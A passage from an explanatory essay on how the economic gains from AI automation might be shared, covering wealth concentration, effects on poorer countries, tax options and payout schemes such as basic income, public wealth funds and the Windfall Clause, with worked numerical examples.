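Trammell replies that a few exceptions would be enough, since those who never tire of accumulating end up with most of the wealth. How long this takes depends on the rate of return. Suppose people who reinvest 90 percent of their returns start with 1 percent of all wealth, and everyone else reinvests half. At a return of 10 percent, the big savers would own half of all wealth after about 120 years. At 30 percent, it would take about 46. So the argument is much more worrying if automation brings very fast growth, since at ordinary returns people would have generations to respond.

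Fortunes have traditionally not lasted because some heirs squander the money and others put it into foundations that give it away. Dividing an estate among several children reduces inequality only if the rich have more children than other people. Trammell and Patel expect squandering and giving to matter less, because families can already set up trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly. American foundations must generally pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but at a return of 20 percent their wealth would still grow by about 15 percent a year. The objection to Trammell and Patel that heirs will run down large fortunes fits the historical record, but it relies on rich families continuing to make mistakes that they have every reason to avoid.

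The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but finds the assumptions absurd. These assumptions require humans to remain in control of AI far more capable than themselves, and courts to protect claims to own whole galaxies. Ben Thompson, replying in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it odd to expect today's property laws to survive such a change. These objections are a good reason to distrust predictions about the next few centuries, but a weaker reason to distrust predictions about the next few decades, when existing laws and owners are more likely to remain in place.

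Zvi also doubts that inequality would matter if everyone had plenty, except that great wealth can buy political power.

### Could pensions and index funds spread the gains?

The table of shareholdings leaves out workplace pensions, which are distributed much more equally. The richest 1 percent own about half of household-held shares but only about 12 percent of the savings in defined-contribution plans, where pensions depend on investment returns. The 12 percent is the sum of the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026) and its figure for the top 0.1 percent. If these plans held as much in shares as households own outside them, the richest 1 percent would own about 31 percent of the combined total, rather than half. Traditional pensions are distributed more equally still, but they promise a fixed income, so an AI boom would mostly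 benefit the employer or government that pays it.

Index funds, which buy small pieces of hundreds of companies, let ordinary savers keep up with the market without guessing which AI company will win. Patel worries that too much of the gain will go to private companies that these funds can't buy. Trammell is less worried, even though he co-wrote the essay. He told Patel that private firms account for well under 20 percent of the total value of American companies, excluding the smallest, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public before long. Both have since filed to do so. But anyone who buys Anthropic shares at a valuation of $965 billion has missed the earlier growth, and would make ten times their money only if the company came to be worth almost $10 trillion.

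Trammell also argues that small savings could support a household if returns were high. At a return of 10 percent, a household would need $600,000 to live on $60,000 a year without drawing down its savings. At 30 percent, it would need $200,000. Returns that high would let many people with a good pension retire early, but they would not help people with nothing invested, and 42 percent of American families owned no shares in 2022.

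## Would the gains reach poorer countries?

Few people in poor countries own shares or belong to a pension fund, so higher profits at AI companies would do little for them directly. Amodei's 2024 essay describes a "dream scenario" in which these countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years. But in February 2026 he told Patel he was worried that growth might be 50 percent a year around Silicon Valley and not much faster than now elsewhere.

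Sub-Saharan Africa would need the full ten years to reach China's present income per person in the dream scenario, going by Amodei's figures. He puts income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 per person, and China's is about $13,000. Growth of 20 percent a year multiplies total income by 6.2 in ten years, and income per person by less if the population is growing. In the bad scenario, ten years of 50 percent growth would make Silicon Valley 58 times as rich, while a country growing by 4 percent a year would be 1.5 times as rich.

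He is especially hopeful about India. According to The Pioneer's *Benefits of AI to be bigger for global south, India*, he has wondered whether its economy could grow by 20 or 25 percent a year, though he admitted that this "sounds absurd".

### How poor countries catch up

Poor countries have many workers and few machines, so an extra machine can add a lot to output there. With the production function from the first section, a country with the same technology as a rich one but a tenth of the capital per worker would offer investors about four times the return. Foreign companies bring equipment and methods, hire cheap labour and sell the products abroad, and wages gradually rise. In practice, bad roads, weak courts and poor schools cancel much of this advantage.

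Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, finds that poor countries as a whole have been catching up only since 2000. If the later date is right, the world's need for workers was not enough to ensure that poor countries caught up.

Full automation would remove the main reason to invest in a poor country, which is cheap labour. In the economy where Y = AK, a machine earns the same return in Lagos as in Texas. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Poor countries could still grow fast, but a country with a fortieth of American income would stay at about a fortieth.

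A poorer country could catch up by saving more. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, investing 30 percent of output gave growth of 10 percent a year, and investing 40 percent would give 15 percent. If the poorer country grew at 15 percent and the richer one at 10, closing a fortyfold gap would take about 83 years. Saving that much is much harder for families who spend most of their income on food.

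Oil and minerals might help a few countries. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building datacentres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for little of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the assets in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

Poor countries could suffer long before machines can do everything. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held in December 2025. Participants expected robots to bring some factories and services back to rich countries, which would undermine growth based on exports. They also thought rich countries would probably want fewer migrants, whose families at home often depend on the money they send. These are experts' opinions about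 an imagined future.

Higher interest rates could harm poorer countries even before they adopt AI. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) model Asian economies in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* and find that well-prepared rich countries adopt AI first, while poorer ones adopt it later and face higher costs of capital in the meantime. A poorer country's government might then have to pay more to borrow for a power station because investors prefer American datacentres. The model implies that the gap is temporary but may last a long time.

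So far, though, the AI boom has helped some countries that followed the traditional route of exporting manufactured goods. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the leading exporters of AI hardware, beat IMF forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. The IMF also raised its growth forecast for Vietnam to 7.5 percent. The outlook worsened for low-income countries with less exposure to AI.

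### Cheap experts, medicines and open models

AI could help most where experts are scarce. Software that reads scans, for example, helps a clinic with no radiologist more than a hospital with twenty. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in rich countries. The Bank estimates that 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones. These figures exclude robots, which are a bigger threat to farm and factory work.

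There is little evidence yet on how much expertise from AI helps. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Even a correct diagnosis does not help patients who cannot get the drug they need. The evidence on AI tutoring is more encouraging, with better learning in several countries.

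Amodei is most optimistic about medicine. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Some inventions would be easy to distribute. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose would require far fewer clinic visits than treating every infection, and releasing modified mosquitoes requires no clinic visits at all. But malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, even though cheap drugs and bed nets have existed for decades, so his guess depends on better delivery as well as better science.

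Open-weight models would let a company in Nairobi run a good AI without paying an American developer, though it would still need chips and electricity. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, so this option may become more limited.

### Losing an export and gaining cheaper imports

Automation also changes a country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. Suppose a country earns $20 billion a year from call centres and programming, and spends it all on imported phones, machines and medicines. Its foreign customers then switch to AI, but automation also makes the imports 40 percent cheaper. The country can still import as much as before if the displaced workers earn $12 billion a year by exporting something else.

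| New export earnings | Imports they buy, valued at old prices | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| $12 billion | $20 billion | None |
| $18 billion | $30 billion | +$10 billion |

The country breaks even if its workers keep 60 percent of their old export earnings. A coffee exporter that still earned $20 billion could buy imports that used to cost $33 billion, so it would gain without using any AI.

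Poorer countries may see the losses from AI before the gains. AI is getting better at office work faster than at factory work, so call centres could close years before robots make phones cheaper. Expecting 25 percent growth in India is risky because the country is a large exporter of programming and office services. The World Bank finds that generative AI is already reshaping jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with global connections.

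### Who has the computers, and who uses AI?

Developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's datacentre capacity, and the 24 poorest countries have less than 0.1 percent, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). A clinic in Malawi can send a scan to a datacentre in Virginia, so the location of datacentres matters less for who can use AI than for who earns the income and who can cut off the service.

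Using AI remotely still requires electricity and an internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack reliable internet, according to the World Bank.

The gap in use is also large. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme, says that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income ones. The report also says that nearly 70 percent of the world's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, but these countries, which include India and China, have most of the world's people. If they have about 85 percent of the world's population, roughly 12 percent of their people use AI, compared with 30 percent in rich countries.

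In *The Global Impact of AI*, IMF economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate how such differences could affect output. Their estimates are based on how many jobs AI could affect in each group of countries, how well prepared the countries are, and whether they can get the technology. AI could strongly affect 60 percent of jobs in rich countries but only 26 percent in low-income ones. The next table shows how much higher output would be after ten years with AI than without it.

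| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Gains of this size would hardly change the gap between countries. If average income is $75,000 in one country and $2,000 in another, the richer country is 37.5 times as rich, and with the high estimates it would be 38.5 times as rich after ten years. If export restrictions halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries would narrow the difference but not remove it.

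The estimates are of little use for judging Amodei's scenarios, because they assume modest productivity gains like those in the task-based studies. Their ranking of countries also depends largely on the assumption that AI raises productivity in proportion to the jobs it can affect. The World Bank treats the small number of affected jobs in poorer countries partly as protection from unemployment, while the IMF economists expect it to lead to a smaller gain. Both can be right, since a farmer whom AI cannot replace may also get little help from it.

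### Little to tax

A government can share AI profits only if it can tax them. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or factory, while dividends can be taxed by the countries where the shareholders live. If a Kenyan law firm pays an American AI developer $100 to draft contracts, Kenya can tax the law firm's own profit and charge sales tax on the $100, but it mostly can't tax the developer's profit. Raising the sales tax would make AI more expensive for Kenyans.

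Patel asked Amodei whether poor countries would have to depend on philanthropy once labour was no longer scarce. Amodei replied that growth is better when it starts within a country, and he proposed building datacentres in Africa, provided that China doesn't own them. One argument for this proposal is that the host country could tax the datacentres' profits. Amodei also suggested helping AI-driven biotech companies start in the developing world, where local people could supervise the AI for as long as it needed supervision.

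Datacentres employ few people once they are running, and most of the profit goes to their owners. A country that attracts one with a long tax holiday may get little more than payments for land and electricity. Local ownership would keep more of the income in the country, but the local owners would first have to raise the money.

### Sharing across borders

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its rivals, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. The United States and the allies that make chips and chipmaking equipment would have to agree on which countries qualify, AI companies would have to provide the services, and the recipient countries would have to accept the political conditions.

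Those conditions could exclude many of the people who most need help, since some of the poorest countries are not democracies. In 2026 Amodei suggested a softer rule, under which companies could sell cures to authoritarian countries but not chips or datacentres. Such coalitions may also start with countries that are already close partners. The World Bank finds that the countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, already have strong defence and trade ties with the United States.

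Philanthropy requires the fewest parties to agree. Donors have to give the money, and local health authorities have to let them work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth and that its employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Amodei says the company already works with groups that deliver medicine in Africa, India and Latin America, because he doesn't expect markets to deliver it there on their own.

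Gifts on this scale could pay for a lot of medicine but could not replace economic growth. A foundation with $100 billion that spent 5 percent of it each year would have about $4 annually for each of the roughly 1.2 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. That is enough for a bed net but only 0.2 percent of average income there.

Shared compute could mean a datacentre that several countries own together, or free use of a developer's chips. Neighbouring governments would have to agree on where to put a joint datacentre and who can use it, and the United States would have to allow the chip exports. Free use requires only the developer's consent, but the developer can withdraw it. The World Bank thinks most countries can benefit without large datacentres, by adapting small, cheap AI tools to local languages and needs. For those countries, spending on electricity and internet access would probably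 do more good than spending on chips.

An international fund could move much more money. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI adds $11 trillion to yearly American output. One percent of that would be $110 billion, or about $90 for each person in sub-Saharan Africa, more than 4 percent of average income there. The US Congress would have to approve the money, and American voters might well object, especially if many of them were losing jobs to AI. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and few have ever met it.

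A fund that relied on a global tax on capital would need even wider agreement, because investors could move their machines to any country that refused to join. Trammell and Patel think such a country might grow so fast that the others could no longer punish it. They expect redistribution between countries to become more valuable after full automation, but call hoping for it "even more utopian" than hoping for a global capital tax.

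## Under what conditions would the gains be widely shared?

A single country can tax its own winners and pay its own losers without asking any other government to agree. How much tax this takes depends on how far wages fall, how fast the economy grows and what people count as a fair share. There are at least three standards:

- **Nobody ends up worse off.** Everyone can buy at least as much as before, even if a few people receive nearly all of the gain.
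- **Everyone receives a substantial part of the gain.** Living standards rise noticeably for all, though the rich may still pull ahead.
- **Inequality does not rise.** Poorer people's incomes grow at least as fast as richer people's.

### How much tax would it take?

Suppose GDP is 100 and workers receive 60 of it, and automation then cuts their total pay to 30. If GDP has grown by 10 percent a year for ten years, it is 259, and 229 of that is non-wage income. A 13 percent tax on that income would replace the lost pay. If GDP has not grown, non-wage income is 70, and the tax would have to be 43 percent.

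The next table adds the other two standards, counting a third of the growth in GDP as a substantial part of the gain.

| What the tax pays for | No growth | 2% growth for ten years | 10% growth for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers get back the pay they lost | 43% | 33% | 13% |
| Workers also receive a third of the growth | 43% | 41% | 36% |
| Workers keep 60% of GDP | 43% | 47% | 55% |

Fast growth makes it much cheaper to protect people from losses, but more expensive to stop inequality from rising. Amodei writes that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". His argument is most convincing if shared prosperity only means that nobody ends up worse off.

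The rates in the table come on top of existing taxes and assume that the new tax doesn't slow growth. They also treat workers as one group, but in Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay falls in cognitive jobs and rises sharply in other jobs. Equal payments to everyone would go to electricians who had no loss to make up, and would still leave many lawyers worse off than before. Making sure that nobody loses would require matching each person's payment to their loss.

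The tax needed to replace lost pay also depends on when growth speeds up. If wages fall from 60 to 30 over three years while GDP grows by 2 percent a year, and growth rises to 10 percent only afterwards, the tax reaches 39 percent in the third year and drops to 17 percent by the tenth.

A government could avoid the peak by setting the tax at 17 percent from the start and borrowing the rest. By the tenth year, it would have borrowed about 41 percent of GDP, not counting interest, and could stop borrowing. But if growth stayed at 2 percent, it would have borrowed about 112 percent of GDP and would still be adding to the debt. It would have to decide whether to borrow in the first few years, before anyone knew whether growth would stay at 2 percent.

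### Would growth and cheap goods be enough?

Some people think new redistribution is unnecessary, because past technology made most people richer through higher pay and lower prices. The data so far are consistent with that view. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory had reviewed 18 months of the company's research and found no significant effect of AI on American jobs.

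Pay could keep rising without any new policy if the economy still needs people for some important tasks and investment keeps up with automation. Even Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could increase in that case. Most workers might then receive a substantial part of the gain, although those in the jobs most exposed to automation could still lose.

Falling prices are less reliable protection. A worker whose pay in dollars halves is no worse off if the cost of living halves too. But if a third of the worker's budget goes on rent that doesn't fall, everything else has to become 75 percent cheaper to make up for the pay cut. AI without a body can more easily lower the price of legal advice and software, which are a small part of most families' spending, than the price of food or childcare.

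Growth and cheap goods might be enough to spread the gains widely if automation stays incomplete, but relying on that is risky. If automation became complete, people would need tax and payment systems that could take years to build.

### The problem with taxing wages

Personal income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and most of the income they tax is wages. If GDP is 100 and wages are 60, a government that takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of other income collects 24. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI and the labour share is about 45 percent, so the same government collects 28.7. Revenue rises, but by less than GDP. If the labour share fell to 45 percent without any growth, revenue would drop to 21.8 just as more people needed help.

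Higher taxes on wages can't solve this, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public finance in the age of AI*. People work less as the tax rises, so there is a maximum that the tax can raise:

maximum revenue ÷ GDP = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30 percent, and 5 percent when it is 5 percent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP. No tax on wages could raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29 percent.

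Brookings, which published *Public finance in the age of AI*, discloses that Korinek serves unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

### Taxing consumption

As wages lose importance, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing what people buy, because a consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't penalise saving. Someone with $100 can spend it now or invest it at 10 percent a year and have $673 after 20 years. A tax that takes a fifth of all spending leaves $80 worth of goods now or $538 worth later, so waiting still multiplies what the person can buy by 6.7. A 50 percent tax on investment income cuts the return to 5 percent, leaving $100 now or $265 later.

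A tax on consumption can still help the poor if the government shares out the revenue equally. Suppose one family buys $20,000 of goods a year and another buys $100,000. At a rate of 25 percent, they pay $5,000 and $25,000. If each then receives $15,000, the poorer family gains $10,000 and the richer one loses $10,000.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent on top of prices. High rates encourage people to buy on the black market or do things for themselves, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax some goods more than others, depending on how easily people can avoid the tax.

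A bigger weakness of a flat consumption tax is that the very rich spend little of their income. At a rate of 37.5 percent, an owner who receives $10 billion a year and spends $50 million would pay about $19 million, or 0.2 percent of income. The government can tax the rest when somebody spends it, but until then the fortune keeps growing. This may not matter much if the aim is for everyone to live well, but the tax is not enough to stop wealth, and the power that comes with it, from concentrating.

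### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax on capital itself, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They admit that it would slow growth more than taxing capital does today.

In a fully automated economy, a tax that reduces investment also lowers the growth rate, which complicates Amodei's argument that AI will make growth robust enough for governments to worry less about the cost of taxes. In the earlier example, investing 30 percent of output gives growth of 10 percent a year. If a tax cuts investment to 25 percent, growth falls to 7.5 percent, and after 20 years the economy is 4.2 times its original size instead of 6.7 times. In today's economy, the same fall in investment would eventually make output about 11 percent lower but wouldn't change the long-run growth rate. Amodei may still be right that a rich society could afford the tax, since growth of 7.5 percent would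 leave plenty to share, but the cost would grow every year.

Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than taxes on living investors would. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had saved for themselves and didn't live to spend.

Capital can also move abroad, and it can move faster when returns are high. Suppose investors have equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and they then invest all their returns from both countries in new machines in the low-tax one. If existing machines don't wear out, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years at a 5 percent return, but after only about two years at 20 percent. Automation removes one reason to stay, since a robot factory doesn't need skilled workers nearby.

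Governments have some ways to tax the gains even when the machines are in another country. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. Taxes on consumption avoid much of the problem because governments collect them where the buyer lives, regardless of where the machines are.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a future in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest almost all of their income. There would then be little consumption to tax, so the government would have to take part of the capital every year. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how impatient people are, and is about 4 percent of the capital a year. At that rate, capital that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year still grows by about 15 percent. With other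 standard assumptions, the best rate is 11 percent. The model relies on the strong assumption that a government could still collect taxes from AI that controlled most of the economy.

### Taxing rents

Taxing rent doesn't have to discourage production. In the earlier example, an AI chip costs $1 an hour to own and run and brings in $3. If the government takes 75 percent of the $2 difference, the owner still makes 50 cents an hour and keeps the chip running. If it takes 75 percent of the whole $3, the owner is left with 75 cents, which doesn't cover the chip's $1 cost.

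The hard part of taxing rent is telling it apart from a reward for risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and one becomes worth $15 billion. The winner seems to have earned $14 billion in rent, but the investors have made only $5 billion across all ten. A 50 percent tax on the $14 billion would leave them with a $2 billion loss and make them less willing to fund the next ten.

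A cash-flow tax solves this in theory by sharing the losses too. At a rate of 78 percent, a company that invests $100 gets $78 back from the government, so it has put in only $22. If the investment brings in $130, the company keeps $28.60, a 30 percent return on its $22, which is the same return it would earn without the tax. Norway's 78 percent tax on oil profits works roughly like this, and companies still drill there. But if the United States taxed AI developers this way, it would have to pay for most of their new datacentres long before it knew whether it would get the money back.

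Land and minerals can't move abroad or shrink in response to a tax. But Trammell and Patel point out that nobody will own land if the tax on it exceeds the rent it earns. Natural resources account for about 5 percent of the world's income, so even a 100 percent tax on that share would raise much less than governments collect now.

### Taxing compute and AI use

A tax on chips or robots is a tax on capital, so it discourages investment in the machines that produce the growth. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore mostly reserve it for a future in which AI absorbs most of the economy's resources.

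They are more favourable to taxing AI use, for example by the token, the unit of text by which developers usually bill customers. But they would tax only what consumers buy and exempt businesses, as sales taxes commonly do. Otherwise, a hospital that used AI to read scans would pay the tax, and so would the software company that supplied the hospital. The exemption makes the tax less harmful, but it removes most of the revenue if businesses are the main buyers.

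### Helping people who lose their jobs

The next table shows how far each way of paying out the money could meet the three standards.

| Payment | Nobody worse off | A substantial part of the gain | No rise in inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | For some workers, for a few years | No | No |
| Retention credits | For some workers, for a while | No | No |
| Basic income | For people on low pay | If it grows with GDP | Only if it is very large |
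| Capital accounts | No, they grow too slowly | If they start early | Only if they hold much of all capital |
| Public wealth fund | For people on low pay, if the fund is large | If the fund is large | Only if it owns much of all capital |
| Windfall Clause | No | Only if profits are enormous | No |

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take one with lower pay. For example, an accountant whose pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000 might get half the difference, $15,000 a year, for two years. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites American evidence that such a scheme got enough people back to work to pay for itself. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance works only if there are jobs to take, and two years of payments can't make up for a permanent fall in pay.

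Retention credits reward companies that keep staff and give them different work. They can preserve jobs during a shock, but Anthropic acknowledges that they can keep weak companies in business and invite fraud. They also don't help young people who never get hired.

Amodei has suggested that rich companies might one day keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. That would help employees of successful companies, who are not the people most in need.

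Retraining has been tested more than most of these ideas, with modest results. A review of 56 randomised American studies, published by Anthropic, found that offering someone a training place raises employment by two to three percentage points. These programmes ran in economies that still had plenty of jobs to train for.

### Universal basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Critics worry that people would stop working. In the largest recent American trial, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and a slightly smaller share of them had jobs.

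A larger trial in Kenya, run by the charity GiveDirectly, covered about 23,000 people in 195 villages. Some villages received about 75 cents per adult a day for two years, some were promised the same amount for twelve years, and some received about $500 per adult at once. After two years, people in the villages that received money were not working less overall, but many had moved from wage work to running their own small businesses. People who were promised twelve years of payments or given the lump sum did better than those given two years of payments, perhaps because they could plan or invest.

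These results suggest that payments of that size are unlikely to make people stop working in large numbers. But donors funded the trials without higher taxes, and there was still demand for the participants' labour. If AI took over most jobs, a small drop in working hours would matter less than whether the payment was enough to live on.

A payment of $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, the same payment would cost about 7 percent of GDP.

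### Capital accounts and public funds

A government can give people assets instead of income. The United States has begun to do this on a small scale, with accounts that start with $1,000 for children born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to all working-age adults, beginning with young people and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and let them withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's summary of Amodei's essay, and the company would like them to receive shares in AI companies too.

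The main obstacle is that the accounts take a long time to grow. At a return of 10 percent a year, $1,000 grows to $5,560 in 18 years but only $1,610 in five. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't protect anyone who loses a job soon.

A public wealth fund holds the assets collectively and pays everyone from the returns. Alaska set one up in 1976 with part of its oil revenue. The fund has about $80 billion for a population of about 740,000. Nearly every resident receives a yearly dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

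Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $360,000 per person. The government aims to spend no more than about 3 percent of it a year, close to $11,000 per person, and puts the money into the national budget instead of sending out cheques. So a fund can provide something like a basic income, but Norway needed three decades and an enormous oil industry to build one that large.

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels describes OpenAI's proposal for a similar fund, which would invest in AI companies and in the businesses that use AI. The proposal doesn't specify where the money would come from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year. At that rate, the fund would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after 27.

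Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would immediately make the largest AI companies transfer 50 percent of their shares to a public fund. According to McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and an initial 5 percent payout would give everyone about $1,000 a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money could go to housing and other public needs.

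A payment of $1,000 wouldn't replace a lost salary, but it would grow if the companies did. That is the main attraction of owning shares, because the payments would rise if AI took over most work, which is when people would need them. If AI disappoints, the payments would stay small, but people would still have their wages. However, a fund that owned half of the largest AI companies would still own far less than half of all capital, so it might not stop inequality from rising.

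The bill could also discourage investment if investors expect the government to take shares again. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Buying the shares at market price would avoid both problems, but the public would gain only if the shares rose further. Sanders's bill would also give the government votes and board seats, making it a part-owner of companies it has to regulate.

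### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also promise, before they earn extreme profits, to share them. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a company sign a binding agreement to give away part of its profits above some very high level, measured as a share of world output. The expected cost of signing is low when such profits seem unlikely, and the agreement doesn't need a new law.

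If the level were 1 percent of world output, the clause would apply to profits above about $1.1 trillion a year. At a rate of 20 percent, a company that made $2.1 trillion would give away $200 billion. But by PitchBook's figures, Anthropic would need a gross profit of at most about $225 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation, and it would owe nothing at that level. The clause would therefore apply if one company came to dominate the world economy, but not in the more likely case that several companies were merely very profitable. A company that dominant might also be too powerful for anyone to enforce the agreement against it.

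### When should the payments start?

Anthropic's June 2026 framework ties the government's response to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, the government would set up capital accounts, wage insurance, retention credits and training grants. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and support people whose benefits had run out. If unemployment rose above any previous peak, the government would need new taxes and permanent income support. Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and possible payments such as a basic income, but doesn't yet recommend any of them. Anthropic has also promised $200 million, according to WBOC.

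Unemployment is a poor guide to whether people are sharing in the gains. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment is only 11.9 percent, although nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. That rate is close to the level at which the framework recommends temporary support and far below the level at which it considers new taxes. If employers could cut pay freely, office workers would mostly lose pay instead of jobs, so the economy might look healthy. The framework also advises governments to watch wages and labour's share of income, which seem better triggers for redistribution.

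OpenAI's April plan also includes safety nets that start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps taxing automated labour. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI deserved credit for writing them down but that most of them were not new.

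Three House Democrats are backing the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax AI, as Mark (2026) reports in *Democrats want special tax (slush fund) on AI companies*.

### Steering the technology

All of these policies are meant to correct people's pay after AI has changed it. A government could instead encourage AI that makes workers more valuable, such as a tool that lets a nurse do some of a doctor's work, and discourage AI that replaces them. Korinek and Lockwood report that Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find this worthwhile when redistribution is costly. A tax on robots, for example, would then do some good by pushing inventors towards other machines, even though it wastes some output.

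Tax rules may now encourage companies to invest in AI systems rather than in training workers. Anthropic cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who points out that American companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face limits on deducting the cost of training workers. Removing those limits would be a cheap first step toward sharing the gains more widely.

Which inventions will help workers is hard to predict. The same AI might let a small law firm take on more clients and let a large one dismiss half its staff. Steering also works less well as machines improve. Korinek and Stiglitz find that it becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value, and Trammell and Patel think machines that can replace people completely will eventually be too profitable to hold back.

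Slowing automation may be more practical than changing its direction. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Slowing to that pace would help workers, but slowing much further would hurt them a lot.

If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support rules and incentives that manage how fast companies replace workers. It wants these measures to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others. Countries would face the same problem if only some of them slowed down.

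## Who would decide how the gains are divided?

If nobody makes a new decision, property law and markets will divide the gains. Owners of datacentres and company shares will keep what those assets earn after tax, and competition will determine how much of the cost savings from AI reaches customers. Legislatures, company boards and founders can change that result, and some people expect AI systems to make such decisions one day.

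| Who decides | What they control | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, workers and customers, through markets | Prices, pay, profits and investment | Legislatures |
| Legislatures | Taxes, benefits and the rules of ownership | Voters, courts and sometimes a president |
| Company boards | One company's prices, investments and dividends | Whoever elects the directors, and legislatures |
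| Founders | The votes attached to their shares, and their own fortunes | Legislatures, and other shareholders if the founders lack a majority of votes |
| AI systems | Whatever people hand over to them | Whoever can still change the AI or switch it off |

Within constitutional limits, a legislature can overrule markets, boards and founders. It could, for example, tax away most of an AI company's profits. So how the gains are divided depends largely on whether legislatures have a reason to act for people who own very little.

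### Why would a government share the gains?

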